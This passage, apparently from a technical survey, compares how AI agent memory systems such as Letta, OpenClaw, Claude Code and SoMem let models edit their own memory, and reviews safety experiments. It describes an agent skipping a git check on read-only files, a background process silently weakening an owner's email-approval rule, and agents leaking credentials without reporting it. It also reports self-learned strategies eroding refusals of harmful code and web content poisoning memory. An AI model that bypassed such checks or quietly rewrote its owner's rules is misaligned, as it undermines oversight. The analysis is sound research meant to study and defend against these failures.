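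The second process, defragmentation, reorganises a memory that has become untidy. After a backup is made, a helper agent splits large files, merges duplicates and arranges everything into 15 to 25 files. In the June 2026 version of Letta's *MemFS*, a user starts defragmentation by asking the agent, and a separate command can restore a backup. Restoring overwrites the current memory, so the agent loses whatever it has learned since the backup unless someone copies that back from the git history.

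### Can a Letta agent edit a read-only file?

In spring 2026, Letta's *syncing-memory-filesystem*, a set of instructions for its agents, described a safeguard against this. A program ran before each commit and rejected changes to any file marked read-only. The agent also could not add, remove or change the mark. Presumably only the developer could make these changes, as with read-only blocks.

This kind of check is weak on its own because the agent can use git's option to skip it from the command line. According to Letta's instructions, the check prevented pushes that the server would reject, so cloud agents seem to have had a second check on the server. An agent that exists only on the user's computer has no such server.

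Letta's November documentation of the file store doesn't mention a read-only mark, so it is unclear whether either barrier still exists. A developer who depends on one should test it by having the agent try to change a protected file.

### What an OpenClaw agent may edit

OpenClaw keeps its memory and instructions in a workspace folder, which is also the agent's working directory.

| File | Contents | When OpenClaw loads it |
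|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| USER.md | The user's preferences, written as directives | Every session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Private sessions with the owner |
| Daily notes | Observations and details from each day | The latest two days' notes in a new session, others through search |
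| DREAMS.md | Summaries of background changes, for people to review | Not loaded as memory |

The documentation is inconsistent about who may write to these files. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, from July 2026, lists AGENTS.md and other instruction files as "Human only". But the default instructions tell the agent to update AGENTS.md when it learns a lesson, and to edit MEMORY.md freely in private sessions. The SOUL.md template tells the agent that the file is "yours to evolve", and OpenClaw asks the agent to tell the user about any change.

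The "Human only" label therefore looks like a convention rather than a restriction in the software. OpenClaw also doesn't seem to require approval for memory edits by default. It lists things an agent can do without asking, including updating USER.md and MEMORY.md and committing the agent's own changes.

OpenClaw automatically creates a git repository in a new workspace if git is installed. But its *Agent workspace* leaves the timing of commits to the user's instructions and conventions. An owner who wants a usable history has to arrange regular commits, because without them an auditor has few versions to compare.

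### What prompts OpenClaw to write

The agent can write to memory during a conversation, on its own or when the user asks it to remember something. Two automatic processes also lead to writes, and both were on by default as of late 2026.

Before OpenClaw summarises a long conversation, it runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save anything important, according to its *Memory overview*. During this turn the agent can only add text to the day's note. The software rejects paragraphs copied from the existing note but can't recognise paraphrases.

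The second is called dreaming and runs at 3 a.m. by default. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* sets out how an item moves from the daily notes into MEMORY.md:

1. A program collects candidates from recent notes, searches and conversations.
2. It scores them on six signals. Relevance, frequency and the variety of searches that found the item make up 69% of the basic score. An item must also pass separate minimums for its score, the number of times it was recalled and the number of different searches.
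3. The program removes candidates that it has labelled as coming from untrusted sources, such as web pages.
4. A model decides whether to add each remaining candidate, merge it with an existing entry or replace an older one.
5. Ordinary code writes the new version of MEMORY.md from the source entries, with a reference to the file and lines behind each promoted item.
6. Before the file changes, OpenClaw saves the old version. It also adds counts and highlights of the changes to DREAMS.md.

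In the July design, the model in step 4 wrote the revised file itself. By November it returned only decisions, which gives it fewer chances to reword entries.

OpenClaw also rejects any rewrite that removes more than 25% of the existing entries. This prevents a sudden collapse like Dynamic Cheatsheet's, but the limit applies to each rewrite separately. If every nightly rewrite removed the full 25% and added nothing, about 13% of the original entries would be left after a week. That is an extreme case, and the saved versions would help with repairs. Still, a limit on total removals over a month would catch gradual loss better.

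The source labels also have a gap. OpenClaw stores them in a database outside the memory text, so a web page can't get the owner's label by claiming to come from the owner. But in July the software didn't track where content came from within a single turn. If the owner asked for a summary of a web page, the agent's summary could get the owner's label because the owner had sent the request. A misleading line from the page might then pass as trusted, as in Cahyono's experiment with the news article. The same document gives an example in which such a summary is labelled untrusted, so the protection may depend on how the text reaches memory.

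### Anthropic's memory tool and Claude Code

Anthropic has two arrangements, one for developers who build their own applications and one inside its coding agent, Claude Code.

In the developer's version, the model outputs a request to view, create, edit, rename or delete a file, and the developer's application carries it out. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, as of November 2026, leaves storage and checks to the developer, who can remove sensitive data, limit file sizes, delete old files and refuse any path outside the memory folder. Because every write passes through the application, the developer can also add a version history or an approval step there.

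If the application follows Anthropic's recommendations, the model receives an error when the text to be replaced doesn't appear in the file or appears more than once. In MemGPT's original code, a failed replacement was silent. Whether the create command can overwrite a file depends on the developer. According to the model's instructions it can, but Anthropic's reference version returns an error if the file exists. If a developer allows overwriting and keeps no copies, one call can erase a whole file.

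Anthropic automatically prompts the model to check its memory first, record progress as it works, and assume that its context window could be reset at any moment. This encourages frequent writing, which helps with interrupted work but gives mistakes more chances to enter the store.

Claude Code separates instructions from memory. People write standing instructions in CLAUDE.md files, which Claude can also edit on request. Claude writes its own notes in a separate folder for each project. Anthropic lists four kinds of notes: facts about the user, corrections and confirmed approaches, project decisions, and where to find outside information. Claude decides what is worth saving and is meant to skip anything it could work out from the code.

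This automatic memory is on by default in local sessions as of November 2026. A user can turn it off with the /memory command, a project setting or an environment variable. The /memory command also opens the notes, which the user can edit or delete.

Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index at the start of a session, whichever comes first. As the index approaches either limit, the software prompts Claude to shorten entries and merge or drop stale ones. If Claude exceeds a limit, the write still succeeds, but the software returns an error with an instruction to rewrite the index. The limits stop the index from growing as ACE's playbook did, but the model still decides what to cut.

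Each note that starts with a standard header records when Claude last wrote it. Anthropic doesn't describe a version history for these notes, so an owner who wants one would have to put the folder under version control. Claude Code deletes conversation transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, so a note can outlast the transcript someone would need to check it.

### The four questions for each product

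| | Letta | OpenClaw | Anthropic's memory tool | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may the model write? | Its own memory files, including its persona. Protection for read-only files is uncertain | Notes, long-term memory and its persona. The documentation conflicts on AGENTS.md | Whatever the developer's application accepts | Notes in the project's memory folder, and CLAUDE.md on request |
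| What triggers a write? | The agent's choice, a periodic review of conversations or a reorganisation | The agent's choice, a user's request, an approaching summary or the nightly process | The model's choice, with a standing instruction to record progress | The model's choice, a user's request or a size warning |
| What checks it? | Git detects conflicting edits, but nothing checks their truth | The nightly process checks scores, sources and losses. Direct edits skip these checks | Whatever the developer adds | The software measures the index after each write |
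| Which original record survives? | Conversation history, plus committed versions of the memory | Retained transcripts and daily notes, plus MEMORY.md as it was before each nightly rewrite | None, unless the developer keeps one | Conversation transcripts, until the retention period ends |

### How a rule about email loses its meaning

Suppose an owner tells a Letta agent, "Ask before sending mail outside the company." The agent saves the sentence in a file that loads on every turn. A month later, a background process shortens the rule to "Ask before sending important mail" while tidying the file. The agent may now send unimportant mail outside the company without asking, even though the new rule reads like a reasonable summary of the old one.

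| Email | Under the original rule | Under the shortened rule |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery date, to a supplier | Ask | Send |
| A draft contract, to a customer | Ask | Ask |
| A redundancy plan, to a colleague | Send | Ask |
| A lunch invitation, to a colleague | Send | Send |

The rule originally depended on who would receive the email, but now it depends on the model's opinion of what is important. The owner may not notice, because the agent still asks before sending contracts.

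The git history would make the change easy to see. With an invented date and message, the relevant commit might look like this:

```
Date:    12 November, 03:10
Message: Tidy communication preferences

- Ask before sending mail outside the company.
+ Ask before sending important mail.
```

The minus sign marks the old wording and the plus sign the new. An auditor can see when the rule changed and, if the background process commits under its own name, whether that process made the commit. The commit message is less reliable because the agent writes it. "Tidy communication preferences" accurately describes the task but doesn't mention that the owner lost a safeguard, so the auditor has to read the changed lines.

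The commit doesn't show whether the owner agreed to the change. The owner might have said the day before that routine emails to suppliers were fine, and only the conversation history would show that. The commit also doesn't show which emails the agent sent under the weaker rule. Finding those requires a log from the mail program.

Most importantly, git doesn't alert anyone. If the background process changes ten lines a night, the shortened rule is one of about 3,650 changed lines after a year. A later defragmentation can make the edit harder to find, because git by default attributes a line moved to another file to the commit that moved it. The old commit still exists, but the auditor has to search further back.

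An owner can make the history more useful by keeping standing rules in a separate file and having a program send an alert whenever that file changes. A few alerts a year are much easier to read than every edit. The owner can then easily restore the original sentence, although this doesn't recall emails already sent or correct copies of the weaker rule in other files.

OpenClaw's nightly process would be less likely to reword the rule, because code builds the new file from existing entries. But the agent could still weaken the rule earlier, by writing in a daily note that the owner "wants to approve important mail". If that note passes the gates, the model can choose it to replace the original rule. An auditor who followed the reference in MEMORY.md would then reach the agent's paraphrase, and would still have to find the conversation.

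The rule might also never reach MEMORY.md. If the owner mentions it once and the agent saves it only in that day's note, OpenClaw stops loading it automatically after the following day. An assistant that rarely writes to outsiders will rarely search for the rule, so the rule may not collect enough recalls for promotion. The promotion score doesn't account for how much harm ignoring the rule could do.

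In Claude Code, a size warning could prompt the same shortening, and the original wording might disappear for good once the transcript expires. The owner could put the rule in CLAUDE.md to keep it apart from Claude's own notes, but Anthropic and OpenClaw both warn that their memory files guide the model without enforcing anything. To enforce a rule, the owner can use OpenClaw's approval settings or have Claude Code run a program before an action that can block it.

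Such a program could enforce the owner's original rule by comparing the recipient's address with a list of company addresses. It couldn't reliably enforce the shortened version, because no simple test identifies an important email. With the original rule in code, the agent would still have to ask before writing to the supplier, even if its note about email had changed.

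## SoMem: edits that must cite an unchangeable record

A git history shows when an agent weakened its owner's rule about email, but someone still has to search old conversations to find out whether the owner agreed. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes SoMem, short for self-organized memory, a system that shortens this search. The model can reorganise its notes as it likes, but each statement links to the conversation it came from, and the model can't alter those conversations.

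### Source, Topic and Core

Source records hold every interaction in its original wording. Topic documents hold the model's own account, which it can rewrite, split and regroup. A short file called Core holds lasting preferences and standing requirements that the model has promoted from the Topic documents, and SoMem puts it in the prompt for every question. Fu and colleagues write an update as two equations:

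Sₜ = Append(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

(Tₜ, Cₜ) = Organize(Sₜ, Tₜ₋₁, Cₜ₋₁)

At update t, ordinary code adds the new interactions x to the Source records S. The model then writes new versions of the Topic documents T and of Core C, using both the earlier versions and Source. Drift remains possible because a revision can build on the model's own previous wording, but the original text is only one link away. *Eywa* (2026) describes a similar division, in which raw evidence never changes but the system can repair, replace or reject the beliefs it derives from that evidence.

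### Recording a job change

In Fu and colleagues' example, a user joins employer A in May 2026 and moves to employer B in August to work on a project called Orion. The Topic document covers both events in one paragraph, with a footnote for each statement.

| Statement | Time in the footnote | Source in the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Joined A in May. | 2026-05 | D1:1 |
| Moved to B in August to work on Orion. | 2026-08 | D2:1 |

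The word "Orion" links to a paragraph in a separate document about the project. If the memory already contains the first statement when the user mentions the move, the update goes as follows:

1. Code archives the new message as Source record D2:1.
2. The model reads the message and the existing paragraph, then drafts the second statement with its footnote and link.
3. SoMem stages the draft, which means it holds the draft apart from the memory in use.
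4. Code checks that the Source records haven't changed, that the paragraph has the required structure, that D2:1 and the Orion link both exist, that the date is valid, and that the edit touches only permitted file paths. An edit to Core must also fit a size limit.
5. If the draft fails a check, SoMem rejects it and the memory stays as it was. If the draft passes, SoMem installs it and repairs any links that moving a file would have broken.
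6. Code then rebuilds three views of the Topic documents: a timeline, an index of which paragraphs link to each other, and a list of the newest paragraphs.

The model never writes the timeline itself, so the timeline can't show July for the move when the footnote shows August. If the model put the wrong month in the footnote, the timeline would be wrong too.

Besides handling new messages, the model periodically reorganises the Topic files that have changed since its last pass. Those edits go through the same checks.

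### What the checks miss

The checks would reject a footnote that cites a nonexistent record, but they don't compare the statement with the record. If the model wrote "Fired from A in August" and cited D2:1, the edit would pass even if that message mentioned only a move. Fu and colleagues leave factual interpretation to the model and acknowledge that the checks can't guarantee a correct or complete memory.

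Omissions are also hard to catch. An edit that deleted the May job along with its footnote would leave no broken reference, so it would probably pass. OpenClaw rejects a nightly rewrite that removes more than a quarter of the entries, but Fu and colleagues list no such limit. They describe an optional test that checks whether a factual question about each new interaction can be answered from memory, and triggers a repair if it can't. The test doesn't cover older facts that a reorganisation might drop.

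The weakened email rule would also get through. Its footnote would lead to the owner's original sentence, "Ask before sending mail outside the company", and anyone who opened it would see the difference. But an agent that finds "Ask before sending important mail" in Core has little reason to open the footnote, because the rule looks clear.

*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests a stricter rule that does check the wording. Every content word in a new value must appear in the cited passage, in the same order. This would block the weakened email rule, because the owner never used the word "important". In the paper's test, the check accepted all 60 supported entries and rejected all 179 altered ones.

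That perfect score is weak evidence that the rule catches other kinds of error. Cui and colleagues made the altered entries by inserting negations, reordering words and substituting words from outside the source, all of which the rule detects. As they define it, the rule would still let a model drop words and save "I do not eat meat" as "eat meat", since the remaining words are in their original order. The rule would also reject many accurate paraphrases, and SoMem's Topic documents consist largely of paraphrase.

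### Recall, with and without the original records

Fu and colleagues' main test used LoCoMo, a benchmark with 1,540 questions about ten long conversations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna wrote the memories and answered the questions for every system in this table.

| What the model could use to answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SoMem | 88.96% |
| E-mem, the strongest other memory system | 86.30% |
| SoMem's Source records only | 86.04% |
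| The full conversation in the prompt | 84.22% |
| SoMem without its Source records | 80.32% |

Removing the Source records lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, while removing the Topic documents lowered it by only 2.9. An agent that only searched the unaltered conversations therefore did almost as well as one that also had the model's notes. The notes helped more on questions that combine several facts, where accuracy was 83.3% with them and 77.0% without. Fu and colleagues built the memory once and then blocked access to parts of it, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would have written if it had never had the Source records.

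On another benchmark, LongMemEval-S, SoMem scored highest overall, with 76.5% against 74.5% for the next-best system and 65.8% with the full history in the prompt. But on questions about facts that had changed, it scored 77.6%, compared with 92.3% for the full history. This weakness matters because the memory is meant to be revised. SoMem may score lower on these questions because the agent sometimes finds the old record and stops before it reaches the newer one. The score also depends on the model, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash it was 91.0%.

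An older model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers. In a separate test on longer histories, GPT-4o-mini accepted 69.3% of SoMem's answers and GPT-6 Sol accepted 84.1%, so the scores depend heavily on the grader.

These benchmarks all test whether an agent can answer questions from a finished memory. None of them measures drift over long use, such as whether the agent's Topic documents are still accurate after a year of reorganising. Access to the Source records could hide drift, because the agent can find the right answer there when the Topic document is wrong.

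### WikiTrace: checking a lesson against the run behind it

A model can usually tell from a conversation whether a user changed jobs, but when it writes a lesson from the log of a failed task, it has to guess which action caused the failure. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiTrace so that an agent can check such a guess before acting on it.

For each past attempt at a task, a model receives the full log, marked as a success or failure. It writes a short diagnosis and at most three lessons, each linked to the diagnosis and the log. WikiTrace never merges, revises or deletes a lesson, and the whole memory is read-only by the time the agent starts new tasks. Lessons therefore can't drift through rewriting, but they can be wrong from the start or contradict each other.

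The agent gets every lesson in its prompt. Its instructions are to open the log whenever an action fails, and whenever a lesson lacks a necessary detail, comes from a failed attempt or conflicts with another lesson.

The log of a past run can show that a rule based on it is wrong. In one case, an agent in a simulated household had to look at a vase under a desk lamp. ExpeL, an older memory system, had given it a rule that the task was complete once the lamp was on and the object was either beside the lamp or in the agent's hand. The agent turned on the lamp next to the vase, declared the task done and failed. ExpeL had not given it the logs behind the rule, one of which showed that a pencil had lain beside the lit lamp for several turns and that the task ended only when the agent picked it up.

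Across eight sets of tasks, agents averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with WikiTrace's lessons alone, and 90.2 with the lessons and the linked logs. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, Lee and colleagues found that it failed 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the logs as well. When they reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of these tasks, so a good deal of this variation is chance.

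Reading the logs may not explain the whole 3.2-point gain. In three simulated text environments, WikiTrace also beat the lessons-only version in runs where the agent never opened a log. The agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons in those runs, so the instruction to check lessons may have made it more selective. A panel of three models judged that opening a log changed the agent's plan in 43% of the runs where it opened one. The models often disagreed, so this figure is approximate.

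### Why memory made agents fail

Lee and colleagues also examined 355 agent failures across five memory systems, including WikiTrace. In each case, the agent had solved the same task in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and assigned a cause.

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a memory item that was wrong | 70 |
| It applied a sound item outside its scope | 41 |
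| It misread or misused a sound item | 45 |
| It followed a sound item when the memory held a better one | 28 |
| The judge found no link to memory | 171 |

The agent followed a memory item in 52% of the failures, but the item was wrong in only 20%. Removing every wrong lesson would therefore leave most of the memory-related failures in place, as *Memadapter*'s tests with accurate memories also suggest. A link to the log can help with some of the remaining failures because it shows the conditions under which a lesson worked. Wrong or out-of-scope items caused 13 failures with WikiTrace and 26 with the lessons alone.

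These counts are based on the agent's written reasoning, which may not be what caused the failure. Lee and colleagues also point out that a link only makes a check possible. The agent still has to open the log and interpret it correctly.

### DerivAudit: incomplete citations and missing support

An auditor who checks a memory's citation can still wrongly conclude that the memory is false. Suppose a user mentions a new job in March and a move to Boston in April, then says in May that they moved because of the job. The model writes "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" but cites only the April conversation, which doesn't give the reason for the move.

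Liu and Zhao developed an audit called DerivAudit to tell such cases apart from memories that the history doesn't support at all:

1. The audit breaks the memory into everything that has to be true. In the Boston example, that means the job, the move and the causal connection between them.
2. Two models independently judge whether the cited passages support each part, and an adjudicator settles any disagreement.
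3. The audit repeats this with up to 12 more passages from the history before the memory was written, and no more than 16 passages in total. The judges can't see which passages the writer cited.
4. If the memory has full support only in the second round, its citations were incomplete. If support is still missing but the search hit its limit, the audit leaves the case unresolved.

In the second round, Liu and Zhao found support for about 60% of the memories with insufficient citations. Of the 400 memories they audited, half from LoCoMo and half from another set of conversations, 17% to 21% still lacked support after the wider search. Human reviewers agreed with the models' labels on 96% of a sample.

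A wider search can also reveal errors in a memory that its cited passages seem to support. For example, one entry recorded that a man named Tim had been learning the violin for about four months. The wider history showed that he had been playing the piano for four months and had only just started the violin.

SoMem's software would accept both the Boston memory and the violin memory, because it checks only that the cited record exists. But SoMem helps auditors by keeping the whole history, not just the cited passages. If it discarded everything uncited, auditors could not confirm many true memories.

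Adding a model to check the meaning of each SoMem edit would not be a simple fix. When Liu and Zhao gave Google's Gemma the wider history, it kept 95.5% of the valid memories with incomplete citations, up from 58.0%, but it also accepted 76.9% of the unsupported memories, up from 66.7%. More detailed checking led Gemma to reject nearly all valid memories. Its acceptance rate for them fell from 93.3% to 2.6% when it had four extra details to verify, all of them true.

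### What linked evidence buys and costs

The main benefit is that people can correct a memory without relying on the model's account of what happened. For example, a reader who doubts the August job change can open D2:1.

The source record shows what the user said at the time, but not whether it is still true. If the user leaves B and never mentions it, the memory will still cite a genuine message. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) proposes recording what each conclusion depends on, so an agent can check whether those conditions still hold. In its main test, this method was nearly as safe as checking everything and needed 37% fewer verification calls.

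At list prices, running SoMem on the LoCoMo test cost $229.73, compared with $6.75 for Mem0, which stores short extracted facts and scored 80.32%. Building the memory cost $118.85 of that, or about $12 per conversation, and each question cost about seven cents. Discounts for repeated input would cut the total to $96.33. In separate runs with two other models, answering each question took five to seven model calls and about 20 seconds. WikiTrace raises the cost per task by less, to 1.17 times that of using the lessons alone, but its prompt grows with every lesson.

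The archive takes little storage, since a user who exchanges 100 messages a day, at roughly 200 bytes each, produces about 7 megabytes of text a year. Privacy is the more serious problem, because the archive keeps everything the user said, including remarks that the model left out of its notes. The agent can search all of it for any later question, and Fu and colleagues show that other models can reuse the same memory. They call for access controls, retention policies and isolated tools in practical use. Deletion is also harder when nobody can alter the archive.

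*Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, argues that a system needn't keep every source forever. It recommends deciding explicitly what to discard by weighing the burden of keeping a record against the need to verify or correct a memory later.

An auditor's time is limited too. Opening two footnotes about a job takes a minute, but auditing 200 memories at DerivAudit's limit of 16 passages each could mean reading 3,200 passages. A person could check standing rules and other high-stakes entries this way, but probably not a whole memory.

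### The four questions for linked designs

| | SoMem | MemTxn | WikiTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the model write? | Topic documents and Core | Proposed values for facts, each with a cited passage | A diagnosis and up to three lessons per run, with no later changes |
| What triggers a write? | New interactions and periodic reorganisation | A proposal from the program that extracts facts | A single pass over past runs, before new tasks begin |
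| What checks it? | Code checks structure, references, dates, paths and Core's size, but not meaning | Code compares the words and their order with the cited passage | Nothing when the model writes a lesson, but the agent can check it before use |
| Which original record survives? | Every interaction | The cited source text, plus earlier versions of each fact | The full log of every run |

Fu and colleagues don't describe a version history for SoMem's Topic documents. An auditor can compare the current email rule with the owner's original sentence, but may not be able to tell when the wording changed. Because the documents are Markdown files, a developer could keep them in a git repository, as Letta does, and record both the evidence for each statement and the history of its wording.

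## Experiments on safety as memory accumulates

*Remembering More, Risking More* measures how often an agent leaks private information, makes promises it has no authority to make or repeats outdated facts, and whether these failures become more frequent as ordinary memories build up. Nobody attacks the agent or plants false entries in its memory during the experiments. The tests of SoMem and WikiTrace measure whether an agent answers questions correctly and completes its tasks.

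### Why a rising count proves little

In one test, an agent answered email from the mailbox of a single employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The mailbox held 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001. The running total of unsafe replies rose over the months whether or not the agent had memory.

A running total of mistakes rises even if the agent makes them at a steady rate. The work also became riskier as Enron approached collapse, because email volume surged and the subjects grew more sensitive. The agent with memory had the higher total, but this comparison can't show whether each extra month of memory made it less safe.

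### Fixed probes and frozen memories

To separate the effect of memory from the effect of the incoming email, the researchers kept the test requests the same and varied only the length of the history:

1. They cleared the agent's memory and replayed the first 200 interactions to build it up again.
2. They froze the memory, so that the test itself could not add anything to it.
3. They gave the agent 40 fixed requests, called probes.
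4. They repeated the procedure with the first 400 interactions, then 600, and so on.

For each probe, the same model answered twice, once with the memories it retrieved and once with none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged both replies. A probe counts as a memory-induced violation if the reply with memory is unsafe, the reply without memory is safe, and the unsafe content matches something in the retrieved memories. The violation rate is the average over the probes:

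qₐ(ℓ) = (1/n) Σ Uₐ(x, ℓ)

Here a is the memory design, ℓ is the number of past interactions, n is the number of probes, and U is 1 if probe x produces a memory-induced violation and 0 if it doesn't. Six violations among 40 probes give a rate of 0.15.

This rate counts the replies that memory made unsafe but doesn't subtract those it made safe, so it can't fall below zero. For a fairer comparison, a human annotator checked 855 pairs of replies and found 83 unsafe replies without memory (9.7%) and 177 with it (20.7%). Memory roughly doubled the number of unsafe replies in that sample, even allowing for those it prevented.

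### Eight memory designs compared

The researchers tested eight designs from MemEngine, the software library that includes versions of MemGPT and Generative Agents. Besides the Enron mailboxes, they used two invented workplaces with about 4,000 interactions each. One was a medical practice with 13 overlapping patient storylines. The other was a university registrar's office, where many students had similar names and circumstances.

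They also scored each design from 0 to 1 on how it retrieves memories, based on its code and retrieval logs. The last column gives the violation rates reported for the two invented workplaces.

| Design | Preference for recent entries | Matching by meaning | Summaries among retrieved entries | Violation rate as history grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term memory | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | Flat, often 0.1–0.2 |
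| Long-term memory | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | Rises to about 0.3–0.5 |
| MemTree | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | Rises to about 0.3–0.5 |
| Self-Controlled Memory | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Rises to about 0.3–0.5 |
| Generative Agents | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.15 | Rises to about 0.3–0.5, fastest at the medical practice |
| MemGPT | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Not singled out |
| MemoryBank | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.25 | Not singled out |
| Full memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not singled out |

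The discussion of the results does not list MemGPT among the designs with large increases or describe it as staying low. The scores and rates are for MemEngine's versions of the systems, which may behave differently from the originals.

Rates were lower on the Enron mailboxes, at roughly 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs came out in the same order.

Much of the difference seems to come from how widely each memory searches. A short-term memory returns only the latest few entries, so a record from March is no longer returned in June. A long-term memory searches all its entries for text with a similar meaning. If a patient with diabetes asks about medication, the closest match may be another diabetic patient's record. In one registrar case, a student named James Wong asked whether another student, James Wang, had resolved his enrollment problems. The agent retrieved a record about Wang and confirmed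 that he had resolved them.

The long-term design stores each entry as written and never summarises or deletes any, yet its violation rate still rose. An agent can therefore become less safe without any drift in the wording of its memory.

The researchers also shuffled the order of the interactions. The upward trend persisted for most designs, even when they shuffled every interaction individually, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order of arrival. But the rate fell substantially for MemTree, which arranges its entries in a branching structure.

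Short-term memory keeps the rate low, but the agent also forgets older facts that its users need. The experiment measured only safety, so it doesn't show how much usefulness each design would lose by retrieving less.

### How a summary turned two payments into a promise

Summaries can create a problem that no single message contains. In one example, the agent had processed two authorised emails, one stating that employee A would receive £15,000 in severance pay and the other that employee B would receive £25,000. The summary in its memory read "Severance payments of £15K–£25K for European staff." When employee C asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

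Two steps caused the error. The summary dropped the names and turned two individual payments into a range for a group. The agent then picked the middle of the range and offered it to someone whose payment nobody had decided. Storing the original emails would have prevented the first step, but the agent might then have told C what A and B were getting.

The severance case shows that summaries can cause violations, but the comparison of designs is weak evidence that they usually do. The researchers conclude that designs that often retrieve summaries tend to have more violations, and they cite Generative Agents as an example. But they score Generative Agents at only 0.15 for summaries, because it mostly retrieves original observations, and its violation rate still rose fastest at the medical practice. The long-term design retrieves no summaries and also did badly.

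### How far to trust the rates

The judge caught all 81 memory-induced violations that the human annotator identified, but it also flagged 80 cases that the annotator rejected. If the main results contain the same proportion of false alarms, reported rates of 0.3 to 0.5 would fall to about 0.15 to 0.25. The judge did worst on the registrar's office, where only about 17 of the 59 cases it flagged were genuine. In one false alarm, the agent had told a student about his own graduation status.

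The researchers argue that such mistakes raise every rate by the same amount and so can't create an upward trend. But the judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe replies written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it. Since retrieved memories seem to make false alarms more likely, a longer history might do so as well. Comparing the judge's errors on short and long histories would settle this.

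The choice of probes also inflates the rates. The main results come from a stress test in which the researchers used harmless requests that had made at least one design fail in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. So none of these figures is an estimate of how often an office assistant would go wrong in ordinary use. The selection may also exaggerate the differences between designs, because more of the probes would have come from designs that failed often in the pilot.

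The findings suggest that software could guard against leaks by checking the retrieved memories before the agent replies, since an agent can't leak a stored record it never retrieved. The researchers built a monitor that checks whether the people and details in those memories fit the request. It caught 97% of violations at the medical practice and 98% at the registrar's office. The reported accuracy scores imply that roughly half of its warnings at the practice and about 60% at the registrar's office were false alarms, measured against the judge's own imperfect labels. Such a monitor could flag replies for review, but blocking every flagged reply would stop a lot of legitimate work.

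### Leaked credentials in OpenClaw and SecLaw

*Remembering More, Risking More* also tests OpenClaw and a similar platform called SecLaw, where the risky entry is a note the agent wrote itself. For example, a user asks for a script that checks whether a service is running, and the agent saves a note on how to use the script. When the user asks for the check in a later session, the agent follows its note, and the output includes credentials such as passwords.

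The researchers prepared 20 tasks of this kind. They kept each note the same and varied the amount of harmless history around it, from none to 20,000 tokens of routine exchanges with developers. They replaced each credential with a unique string. A program could detect a leak by searching for that string in the agent's reply, the files it wrote and the log of its tool calls, so these results don't depend on a judge.

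The paper's chart prints a rate beside each point. Read in the order of the legend, the rates give the following numbers of leaks out of 20 tasks:

| Platform and model | No history | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, Opus 4.6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenClaw, Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| OpenClaw, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
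| SecLaw, Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| SecLaw, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| SecLaw, GPT-5.4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Total out of 140 | 0 | 8 | 24 | 28 |

It is uncertain which row belongs to which model. The assignment used here matches the text's account of GPT-5.4 but conflicts with its statement that Opus had the smallest increase. The totals don't depend on the assignment. Most of the increase came within the first 10,000 tokens.

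With only 20 tasks, a difference of one or two leaks between models means little, though a rise from zero to seven is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5.4 leaked in two tasks on OpenClaw and six on SecLaw, which suggests that the software around the model may also matter.

No agent flagged the unsafe behaviour in any of these tests, so an owner who relied on the agent to report problems would not have learned of it.

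The researchers offer two explanations. One is dilution, in which safety instructions have less influence as the surrounding text grows. The other is that routine exchanges about configurations and services make it seem normal for credentials to appear in the output. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because the added history was both long and full of such exchanges. Adding 20,000 tokens about an unrelated subject, such as cooking, would help tell them apart.

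If volume is the cause, a cap on what loads into the prompt should help. Claude Code, for example, loads at most 25 kilobytes of its memory index, or very roughly 6,000 tokens. If the subject matter is the cause, even a short memory about configurations could be risky.

### Coding strategies that weakened refusals

In those tests, the researchers supplied the added history. Shao and colleagues, who also tested self-written tools, studied an agent that learns from its own work. They ran a coding agent called SE-Agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large Alibaba model. Over three rounds, the agent fixed ordinary software bugs and distilled strategies from its attempts. They then gave it requests for harmful code, first without the strategies and then with them in the prompt.

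| Condition | Refused | Produced the harmful result |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With its strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With its strategies and a warning | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The refusal rate had fallen by 45 percentage points. Warning the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the rate by 12.5 points.

The drop is striking because the strategies came from legitimate work and the model's weights didn't change. But the experiment used one model and compared the strategies only with an empty memory. It had no condition with neutral text of the same length, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the content of the strategies.

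Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a similar effect with agents on the web and in simulated physical environments. Experience from harmless tasks alone could make the agents less safe in high-risk situations. The researchers attribute this to the agents reading mostly about carrying tasks out, which makes them more inclined to act than to refuse. The decline in safety was smaller when the agents also met harmful tasks and stored experiences of refusing them.

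### When good ratings teach the wrong lesson

A memory of past feedback can also lead an agent to pursue the feedback instead of the user's interests. Shao and colleagues tested this in two ways, and the results support different conclusions.

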